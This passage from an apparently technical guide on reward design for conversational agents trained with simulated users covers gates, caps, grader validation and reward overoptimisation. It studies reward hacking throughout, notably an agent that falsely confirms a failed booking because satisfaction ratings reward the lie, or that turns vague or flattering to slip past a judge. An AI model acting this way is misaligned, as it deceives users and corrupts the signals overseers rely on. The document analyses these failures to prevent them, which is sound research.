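so a reply that lowers her distress from 70 to 50 and raises her trust from 30 to 40 earns 0.15. Zhu and colleagues centre these credits, which lets them shift credit between turns without altering the outcome signal. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model from −22.4 to +22.4 on their test, where zero means that the user ended as she began. It also gained 12.4 points on SAGE, the benchmark from which RLVER took its users. These gains are over the untrained model, so they include everything the training did and not only the effect of the turn credits.

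Even a change in mood comes too early to credit a question whose benefit appears two turns later. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) deal with this by simulating what follows. To score a reply m after a history h, they let the agent and a simulated user continue the conversation several times, and compute

reward(m) = average of R(h, m, f), over continuations f.

R scores the whole conversation by adding three parts:

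R = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + engagement score.

The task score compares the final document or answer with a reference. The middle term subtracts a penalty for length, at a rate λ, up to a maximum of one point. A judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. CollabLLM covers only the next few turns, whereas hindsight simulation, described in the previous section, covers what happens after the customer leaves.

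In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The assistant can either write code at once, adding steps the user never asked for, such as removing common words, or first ask which tokeniser to use and how to handle errors. A judge of helpfulness prefers the code. Both replies get a task score of zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the simulation runs two or three turns further, the question scores much higher because the user's answers lead to a correct function.

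In document editing, Wu and colleagues compared rewards that look one, two or three turns ahead with rewards that score only the immediate reply. One of the immediate rewards used the whole formula for R. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement. They recommend two turns as a compromise between results and computation, since every candidate reply needs its own set of simulated continuations.

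Their best evidence is a study in which 201 participants wrote documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained agent than with the untrained one, and people finished 10.4% sooner. But the agent had also learned to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. One participant complained of having to repeat information. The penalty for length did not prevent this, perhaps because the simulated users in training usually had more to reveal.

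### Weighted sums and gates

CollabLLM's formula adds scores for different things, such as task success and engagement, so a high engagement score can offset a failed task. This is harmless as long as engagement and success rise together. When they conflict, their relative weights matter, and sometimes no weighting is right.

In the first section's two conversations where the booking tool returned an error, the customer rated the false confirmation 9 and the honest report 4. A developer who knows that satisfaction is an imperfect guide might make it only half of the reward and use an outcome check for the other half. Neither conversation produced a booking, so the outcome score is 0 for both. The lie receives a reward of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the honest report receives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the outcome check instead gives both full marks because the database is correctly unchanged, the rewards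 are 0.95 and 0.70, so the lie still receives more. The section on flattery describes an experiment in which agents learned to tell lies of this kind.

Reducing the weight on satisfaction doesn't help. At a weight of 0.05, the lie still earns more than the honest report (0.045 against 0.020). The gap is smaller, but GRPO removes even that benefit when it divides by the standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that this division cancels any factor common to the whole group. In a group where the tool always fails, with two lies and two honest reports, each lie gets an advantage of +1 and each honest report −1, whatever the weight. *GDPO* (2026), a method for training on several rewards, avoids this cancellation by standardising each reward separately before applying the weights. The advantages then shrink with the weight, but the lie's is still higher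 than the honest report's.

A gate lets one score count only when another score passes a test. The table shows two gates applied to the four conversations with the birthday organiser from the first section.

| What happened | Half satisfaction, half outcome | Satisfaction, if the task succeeded | Satisfaction, if the agent said nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked the table and passed on the allergy | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
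| Tool error; announced a booking | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Booked the table after needless questions | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tool error; admitted it | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the gate tests for task success, the lie and the admission both get a reward of 0, so when the tool fails in every attempt, the agent learns nothing about which to prefer. If the gate tests for truthfulness instead, the lie gets 0 and the admission gets 0.4, and the rewards rank all four conversations in the order most people would choose.

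This gate needs a grader with access to the tool's output, which the simulated customer doesn't have. For a booking, a program could check that any confirmation number the agent gives matches one the tool returned. For claims in free text, a judge would have to compare the agent's messages with the tool log.

Such a judge can make a fair number of mistakes before lying earns more reward than honesty. If it misses a share m of the lies and never flags an honest report as false, a lie earns 0.9m on average, which exceeds 0.4 only when m is above 44%. If it also wrongly flags a tenth of honest reports, the limit drops to 40%. These figures assume that the misses are random, but an agent in training will tend to find the wordings that the judge misses. It may also learn to be vague, since "I've passed on your request" is hard to call false.

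Experiments with other objectives support the use of gates. *GDPO* reports that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often pursues the easy one regardless of how the two are weighted. Giving the easy reward only when the hard one reached a minimum score improved results on the hard one more than increasing its weight did. This finding should apply to satisfaction scores, which are usually easier to raise than task success when a tool is failing, though the experiments did not involve simulated customers. *CONCUR* (2026) uses a gate for a similar purpose in its writing tasks, where the credit given for a reward model's score depends on how well the text meets the stated criteria.

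Gates and sums also work together. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) train simulated users with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies out its instructions, repeats itself word for word or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. The terms in brackets reward the simulated user for conveying its whole goal, sounding like a real user, and ending the conversation at the right point. The full reward produced usable conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% without the naturalness term and 18.1% without the termination term. These comparisons support keeping several terms inside the brackets, but they don't measure what the quality gate contributes.

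The same form would suit the booking agent. Multiplying truthfulness by the half-and-half reward gives the four conversations 0.95, 0, 0.75 and 0.20. This keeps them in the right order and widens the gap between the tedious success and the honest failure to 0.55, compared with 0.1 when truthfulness is multiplied by satisfaction alone.

### Caps and yes-or-no verdicts

Satisfaction scores are often least informative near the top of the scale. A customer who got the right table has little reason to give a 10 instead of an 8, and an agent that keeps trying for the 10 may use compliments to get it. Capping the reward at a score of 8 removes the incentive to raise the score further.

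The clearest example comes from training simulated users, not assistants. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a judge two messages, one by a real person and one by the model, and ask which the person wrote. A score of 1 means the real message seems much more human, and 7 means the model's does. The reward is

(min(score, 5) − 1) / 6,

so scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn two thirds of a point. Their reason is that a message can't be much more human than one that a human wrote. If the judge thinks it is, the model has probably found a weakness in the judge, and this did happen in preliminary runs.

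Satisfaction has no such natural limit, because there is no reference for how satisfied a customer should be. *EIBench* sets a limit for each scenario. It specifies a starting state, a realistic success and a clear failure, then rescales the final state so that these score 0, +1 and −1, and caps scores at +1 and −1. Suppose a customer demands a refund that the rules forbid. Her negative emotion starts at 80, and 30 counts as success. If she ends at 55, that part of the score is (80 − 55) / (80 − 30) = 0.5. Ending at 30 earns 1, and so does ending at 10. Success in these scenarios requires the agent to keep to the refusal and leave the customer less frustrated, but she doesn't have to be happy with the answer.

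A cap limits how much an agent can gain by pleasing the grader, but it doesn't change the order of the scores below it. With a cap of 8, the false confirmation gets a reward of 8 and the honest report still gets 4.

A reward can go further and replace the scale with a yes-or-no verdict. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model for emotional companionship, adds two such verdicts. The first is 1 if a judge rates the reply as sounding human. The second is 1 if a judge rates the reply as more empathetic than a reference answer by Gemini 2.5 Pro that had scored 3 out of 5. The reward doesn't depend on how much more empathetic the reply is.

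Zhang and colleagues also tested these choices on a conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters, which had come to favour long replies. When they trained the agent on the model's raw score, replies began to grow towards the maximum length after about 3,000 samples. When they used the estimated probability that a reply beat the reference, this began at around 4,000. Converting that probability to 0 or 1 delayed the growth further. They argue that people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on the difference, and that a reward of 0 or 1 gives the agent fewer small gains to exploit. The evidence shows only that these choices delay the problem, and it comes from one reward model with one known bias.

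Attempts tie more often when the reward is a pass-or-fail verdict. If an agent beats the reference 95% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 66% of groups, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. Zhang and colleagues therefore discarded cases where the agent already scored high with little variation. A threshold works best where the agent passes about half the time, so the developer has to raise it as the agent improves.

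### When the scores are close

Fine-grained ratings seldom tie, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a chance difference between them into an advantage as large as a real difference would produce, as the first section showed.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does little harm when rewards are pass-or-fail. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that in a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535, so the division can favour one group over another by a factor of at most 1.51. The standard deviation of satisfaction scores has no such lower limit.

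*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by writing each reward as r = f + e, where f is the reply's true merit and e is the grader's error. Suppose the errors have a variance of 0.25. If the true merits in a group have a variance of 4, error makes up about 6% of the variation in reward. If the replies are nearly equal and their merits have a variance of 0.01, error makes up 96%. After the division, both groups affect the agent equally strongly. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the noise stays the same, a tenfold drop in the standard deviation makes the bound a hundred times larger.

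Some experimental evidence supports the first section's remedy of leaving out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that this improved both the quality and the variety of replies when the reward model was trained on comparisons, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and error-free.

Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many tasks. If a group's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the batch's is 1.5, the advantages in that group shrink to about a fifteenth of what group scaling would give. This keeps the reward on a steady scale and gives near-ties little weight. It also gives less weight to tasks where small differences in ratings are real and important, as when a customer barely notices whether the agent asked about the allergy.

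## Checking the score against people before training

Comparing the score with real people's ratings shows how much of it is noise and how much of the rest reflects good service. This takes a few hundred conversations that people have held with the untrained agent and rated, which cost little compared with a training run. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid 530 people £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in all, and collected 8,473 short conversations.

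Each person should rate the agent twice, once at the end of the conversation and again after learning what the agent really did. In the human study by Liang and colleagues, only the later rating exposed the chatbot that lied. None of the studies in this section sets a pass mark for a grader, so the sample sizes and stopping rules below are judgements, based mostly on how much the result could vary by chance.

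### Agreement

The first thing to establish is whether the grader's scores rise and fall with people's. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by putting the same n conversations in order twice, once by each set of scores. If d is the difference between a conversation's two ranks, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0 and opposite orders −1.

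Naous and colleagues tested their simulated users on 4,000 ChatGPT conversations that they had kept out of training. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.49 with the reference ratings (0.24 to 0.33 for versions built on the Qwen models). However, the reference ratings were Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates, based partly on what the user typed next. The 0.49 came from Gemini itself, which could only partly reproduce its own estimates when it had to rate replies without seeing the user's next message.

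They also used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing that people had rated. On these, the prompted simulated users reached 0.24 to 0.34, and the trained ones 0.38 to 0.40. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between tasks. The smallest prompted model reached 0.38 on tutoring but only 0.07 on documents, which is hard to tell from zero.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives 0.3 to 0.5 as the typical correlation between two people's ratings of a conversation's quality, so a score that correlates at 0.4 with a person's ratings agrees with them about as closely as another person would. A person's consistency with their own earlier judgements is a stricter standard. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, it recovered the overall ranking of four chatbots but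 fell far short of people's self-consistency on individual judgements.

It is also unclear how much a higher correlation improves training. In Naous and colleagues' experiment, the prompted model's scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with real ratings, yet using them as the reward produced most of the improvement. Checking agreement with people's ratings is therefore more useful for detecting a broken grader than for choosing between two decent ones.

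A measured correlation of 0.40 between the grader's scores and people's ratings has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.55 with 100 rated conversations, and roughly 0.31 to 0.48 with 400. A reasonable plan is to have people rate 400 conversations, with at least 100 for each main type of task, and to have a second person rate a quarter of the 400. The developer should stop if the interval for any main type of task includes zero, or if the grader agrees with people less than half as well as the second person does.

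### Bias

A grader can put conversations in roughly the right order and still score them too high. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated ratings with real ones. In the study, 451 people played the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and filled in a survey afterwards. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, also served 31 simulated users with the same tasks.

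GPT-5.1, whose ratings were fairly typical of the simulated users, scored the agent's overall performance 18% of the scale higher than people did. The gap was widest on whether the agent seemed human, at 1.11 points on a three-point scale. On willingness to use the agent again, the gap was 0.83 points on a five-point scale. But GPT-5.1 scored task completion slightly lower than people did.

If a simulated customer overrates every conversation by the same amount, the error would do no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but it would matter for a cap or a threshold. If the customer is too generous by 18% of a ten-point scale, a cap at 8 takes effect at a level of service that people would rate about 6.4. Uneven generosity is worse because subtracting the mean doesn't remove it. A grader that overrates a natural manner and slightly underrates finished work rewards the agent too much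 for its manner.

For this reason, the developer should measure the bias separately for different kinds of conversation. For the booking agent, these would include real bookings, false confirmations, honest reports of failure, correct refusals and bookings after needless questions. Fifty conversations of each kind would be enough to estimate the average gap between the grader's scores and people's to within about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, if the individual gaps have a standard deviation of 1. A simple rule is not to train if the grader ranks any two kinds in the opposite order from informed people. A simulated user that can't see the booking tool would fail this test, because it scores false confirmations higher than honest reports of failure.

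People need to be informed because their verdicts can also mislead. Of the conversations that τ-bench's outcome check scored 0, Zhou and colleagues' participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those it scored 1, they judged a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what people care about, including the difference between a failure and a correct refusal. That probably explains part of the disagreement, but some participants may have believed an agent that had made the wrong change, and τ-bench's tasks have known faults. The study can't separate these causes, but a developer can do so by reading 50 of the conversations on which people and the check disagree.

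Even a simulated score that matched people's scores exactly would not remove every bias. Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots trained on people's preferences became more flattering and more verbose, and that participants preferred these chatbots.

### Stability

Developers rarely have a strong reason to choose one model over another as the simulated user, so a result should not depend much on that choice. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Averaged over three runs, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking gave results in between. These figures come from an outcome check, so they show that the choice of simulated user changes what the agent achieves.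 The simulated users' ratings of the agent could vary more or less than this.

Seshadri and colleagues also asked which people the simulated user represents worst. They recruited about 40 participants for most groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks. They sorted the tasks into difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user, then averaged the gap between its success with people and with the simulated user at each level.

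| Participants | Agent's success | Average gap from simulation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
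| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated user matched speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) least well and, among younger participants, matched Indians equally poorly. The agent also had its lowest success rate with AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, completing only 33.4% of their tasks. Part of the gap between simulated and real users in every group comes from the method. A task that failed in all five simulated runs may have failed by chance, and would then be more likely to succeed on another attempt with any user. But this affects all groups alike, so it can't explain the differences between them.

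The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated user. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulated user. Real customers misunderstood their instructions or followed them only partly. An agent trained on simulated customers gets less practice at recovering from these mistakes.

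Testing the score's stability requires no people. The developer can run 50 tasks with eight attempts each, then score every conversation twice with the same grader and a third time with a different model or a reworded prompt. Half the average squared difference between the same grader's two scores estimates the variance of its noise. If this exceeds half the variance among attempts at the same task, most of the variation GRPO would learn from is noise, and training should wait. Training should also wait if changing the simulated user reverses the ranking of two agents that people can clearly tell apart. To compare groups of customers, about 40 people with four conversations each are enough to reveal gaps as large as those in the table.

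### Coverage

A score may be sound for every conversation the developer has checked, but the simulated users may never produce some of the conversations that real customers do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ChatGPT users, using 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each simulated user received the real users' goals. A language model described the user's behavior in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. A program then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

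If P is the share of real conversations in each cluster, Q the share of simulated ones, and M the average of the two, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M).

The measure is zero when the two distributions are the same. For coding, it ranged from 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.61 for a small Qwen model, compared with 0.03 between two sets of real users. Every simulated user was further off for writing, at 0.41 or more. The 0.03 between real users is mostly chance, since two random samples of n conversations spread over k clusters differ by about (k − 1)/(4n), which is 0.025 here.

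Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who ask for alternatives and reject proposed solutions, but it missed terse, businesslike and commanding users. It also invented cheerful users who exchange pleasantries and thank the assistant profusely. An agent trained on satisfaction scores from these simulated users may never meet the brusque customers who are hardest to satisfy. Simulated users can also fail to reproduce differences between groups of customers, and averages can hide this. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Chen in which simulated customers differed less between groups than real customers did.

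Results from one kind of task don't always carry over to another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. But in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 46.9 on a 100-point index of resemblance to people. The best simulated user scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7. Zhou and colleagues attribute such results to specialised models having trouble following complex role-playing instructions.

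Prompting doesn't reliably make simulated users behave more like people. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The agent's success rates with the simulated user also moved further from its success rates with people. Mixing simulated users did better in Mehri and colleagues' tests if the users behaved differently from each other. Randomly choosing GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro to play the user in each coding conversation reduced the gap from 0.246 to 0.226, a real but small improvement.

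A developer can use 50 clusters instead of 500, because Mehri and colleagues ranked the simulated users almost identically with either number. With 50 clusters, 500 real and 500 simulated conversations are enough to keep the difference due to chance at about 0.025. The list of missing behaviours is more useful than the total. If a behaviour appears in at least 5% of real conversations but is less than a fifth as common in simulated ones, then before training begins the developer should add simulated users who show it.

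### The pressure test

Training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, so the grader's ranking has to be accurate at the top, which good agreement elsewhere in the ranking doesn't guarantee. *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated user for testing search assistants, ranked twelve systems and matched the official evaluation on the order of about five in six pairs. But GRPO compares attempts at one task rather than whole systems, so this result doesn't show that the simulated user would rank those attempts correctly.

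In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all replies, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with stored reference scores, but among replies to the same prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Picking the reply GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one.

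The overall figure is so much higher because some prompts get better answers than others, whoever replies. If b is the share of each score's variance that lies between prompts, and w the share within them, then

r = √(b₁b₂) × r_between + √(w₁w₂) × r_within.

Landesberg reports between-prompt shares of 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference. Putting these into the formula gives 0.77 × 0.53 + 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.41 + 0.06. A judge that could not tell replies to the same prompt apart would still have scored 0.41, but a model trained on its scores with GRPO would have learned nothing from them.

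Ties made the problem worse, because GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores and two thirds of the pairs tied. With two replies to choose from, asking it to compare them directly cut ties to 4% and raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. Some very easy pairs inflate both figures, and Landesberg warns that the gain is less dependable with four replies. Direct comparisons also need to be run in both orders, since Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users favour certain positions on the screen more than people do.

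Even when the grader's scores correlate highly with people's among attempts at the same task, its top-scored attempt can be the worst one. Suppose the booking agent makes 100 attempts when the restaurant is full. Ninety-nine are honest, and the grader ranks them in the right order. The other is a false confirmation, which should rank last, but the grader ranks it first. The squared rank differences sum to 99² + 99 = 9,900, so the rank correlation is still 0.94.

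The pressure test exposes such failures by selecting the highest-scored of n attempts, for n = 4, 16 and 64, and having people compare it with a random attempt. This selection is a mild form of optimisation, and the next section explains the mathematics. The table shows the expected results if 1% of attempts are lies and the grader is otherwise perfect.

| Attempts (n) | Chance that at least one is a lie | People prefer the choice, perfect grader | People prefer the choice, grader fooled by lies |
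|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 77% |
| 16 | 15% | 94% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 98% | 52% |

The two graders look almost the same at n = 4, but the fooled grader does little better than chance at n = 64.

A workable version of this check uses 200 tasks. The untrained agent attempts each task 64 times, and the developer scores the attempts with the same reward planned for training, including any gates and caps. For each task, the developer picks the highest-scoring attempt from the first 4, from the first 16 and from all 64, breaking ties at random. People compare each pick with a separate random attempt, seeing the two in random order and with the tool log. This takes 600 human comparisons and 12,800 simulated conversations, somewhat fewer conversations than Zhao and colleagues' training run. For each group size, the percentage of comparisons in which people prefer the pick has a standard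 error of about three points. When several comparisons share a task, resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg does, gives fair confidence intervals.

Even a perfect grader gains only four points between 16 and 64 replies, so people should also directly compare the top-scoring reply of 16 with the top-scoring reply of 64 wherever the two differ. If people don't clearly prefer the top-scoring reply of 16 to that of 4, the developer should not train on the score. If their preference grows up to 16 replies and then stalls, the developer should optimise only lightly against the score. These limits are a judgement, because Landesberg's main results stop at four replies and rely on stored scores.

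A pass at 64 only covers behavior the untrained agent already shows fairly often. A trick that appears once in ten thousand conversations would hardly affect the result, but training can make it common if the grader rewards it.

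## How far a score can be optimised before quality falls

Picking the highest-scoring of several attempts, as in the pressure test, always raises the score. How much quality rises, and when further optimisation starts to lower it, depend on the grader's errors.

### Quality plus error

As before, split each attempt's score into its true merit and the grader's error:

score = quality + error.

Suppose a score is the sum of an attempt's true quality and an error, which are independent and each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 16 attempts has an average score of 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to that score, so the attempt's average quality is 1.25. The best-scoring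 of 1,000 attempts has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29.

Half of the apparent gain is an illusion, but quality still rises whenever the score does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for unequal variances. With both means at zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the errors in the score are normally distributed, independent of quality and have three times its variance, quality rises on average a quarter as fast as the score. Such errors make optimisation less efficient, but a higher score still predicts higher quality. Quality can stall or fall only if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or if the errors depend on quality.

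### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in quality if the score's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has sufficiently lighter tails. A distribution has heavy tails if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

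For example, if the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, and quality remains normal, an attempt with a score of 10 has an expected quality of about 0.4, and one with a score of 40 about 0.1. With normal errors, a score of 10 would imply an expected quality of 5. An error of 40 is rare, but a quality anywhere near 40 is so much rarer that a score of 40 almost certainly comes from a very large error on a reply of ordinary quality.

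A limit on KL distance doesn't stop an agent from exploiting rare, large scoring errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so one reply in a billion has an error above 1,000. An agent that learns to produce such replies once in a thousand conversations, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 1.5 at a KL distance of only 0.013 nats. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 100,000 conversations, the gain is the same but the KL distance is only 0.0002 nats. By comparison, raising the average of a normally distributed score by 1.5 standard deviations requires a KL distance of at least 1.1 nats.

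Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked normally distributed. A satisfaction rating from 1 to 10 can't have heavy-tailed errors, because no error can exceed nine points. The danger from heavy tails therefore applies to reward models with unlimited scores, and capping the scores removes it.

### Errors that favour bad replies

Bounded scores can still mislead if the grader overrates bad replies the most. Suppose 90% of the booking agent's attempts are honest and the grader scores them exactly right, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% are false confirmations with a quality of −2, but their scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, because some customers are delighted and others suspicious.

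| Score | Share of attempts with this score that are false confirmations | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 62% | −0.09 |
| 4 | 96% | −1.74 |

Optimising up to a score of 2 improves the service, but continuing to 4 ruins it. All the tails here are normal, but the scores of lies vary more than those of honest answers, so lies take up much of the top of the scale. The pressure test therefore covers the top of the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome of training depends on the grader's accuracy there rather than its average accuracy.

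Quality can also fall when the grader is unbiased. Kwa and colleagues describe a grader whose errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only on middling replies. Keeping only the replies with the very highest scores brings quality back to the average, because only an error can produce a score that high.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the error in language-model judges' scores into noise and bias, such as higher scores for longer or more flattering replies. The agent can learn to exploit bias by writing such replies, but it can't learn to control the noise.

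### Gao's curves

Tracking quality through a whole training run would require people to rate replies at many points. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies by marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised a GPT-3 model against each small model, either by picking the best of n replies or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

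Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 16 replies gives 1.84 nats and a d of 1.35. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the results fitted

best-of-n: quality = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(a − b × log d),

where a and b are positive numbers that differ between the two methods and depend on the small reward model. The simple model of independent normal errors explains the a. With equal variances, moving the agent a distance d in the most efficient way raises the score by 2d and quality by d, a straight line with a = 1 and b = 0. The b measures how far reality departs from that line. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to small reward models misjudging replies unlike those they had learned from. Kwa and colleagues likewise blame errors that depend on quality,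 though they can't exclude heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

With best-of-n, quality peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), where the slope a − 2bd is zero. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at b × d when d = exp(a/b − 1), where the slope a − b − b log d is zero. Best-of-n has lost its whole gain at twice the peak's d, or four times the peak's KL distance. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance, so its decline is more gradual and easier to overlook.

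The pressure test can roughly forecast where quality peaks if people give ratings as well as preferences. Suppose the chosen replies beat the average by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.99 points at n = 4, 16 and 64. These figures fit a = 1 and b = 0.25, which puts the peak at d = 2, or about 150 attempts. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation: they chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it up to n = 60,000. The forecast doesn't give a KL limit for reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL distance for the same improvement.

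Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they could be optimised further before quality fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger agent, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL distance.

One prompt in these experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest of 10 replies and a description of a tornado highest of 100. It gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48. But the gold model's highest score among the listed replies, 0.55, went to one about potholes, above the sponge. The experiments measure quality by the gold model's score, so a false confirmation that both models scored highly would not show up as a decline.

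The curves also describe single replies and one fixed reward model. KL distance adds up over a conversation, so a change of 0.5 nats per reply becomes 4.5 nats over nine turns, and a limit that suited single replies would be wrong for a booking agent. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the grader, which theirs could not.

Later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proposed a new formula that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their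 results. They liken optimising a reward to choosing among normally distributed values using noisy comparisons, which is close to the simple model above.

### Judges, rubrics and conversations

Recent experiments have found the same rise and fall with other graders. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a grader checked replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria. An agent trained on medical questions improved on a separate set of hard health questions until about step 240, when its gold score reached 31.2%. The gold score then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. In the run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak while the training grader's score kept rising.

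*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained agents against small judges and used a much larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. Agents trained with judges that gave a verdict directly earned high rewards quickly, but their gold scores then fell very low. When the judge reasoned before scoring, the gold score peaked higher and fell less, but still fell. It isn't settled whether reasoning generally helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports another study in which reasoning graders did better on validation tasks but often lost that lead once an agent trained against them.

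The closest evidence for simulated users comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), whose remedy the section on repair describes. An agent held whole conversations with a simulated user, and its reward was the average of a reward model's scores for its replies. The reward kept rising, but the agent's results on MindEval, a separate measure, improved and then declined. The curves resembled those from training on single replies, and the agent exploited the same patterns, so training on whole conversations doesn't in itself prevent the decline. Because the reward model did the scoring, not the simulated user, the experiment can't show when quality would peak if the reward were the simulated user's satisfaction ratings.

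### Why correct ranking is not enough

A developer has little chance of finding a score that is imperfect but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions avoid this only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

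The reason is that random choice makes the spacing of the rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose a satisfaction score and true quality agree on the order of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Satisfaction | True quality |
|---|---|---|
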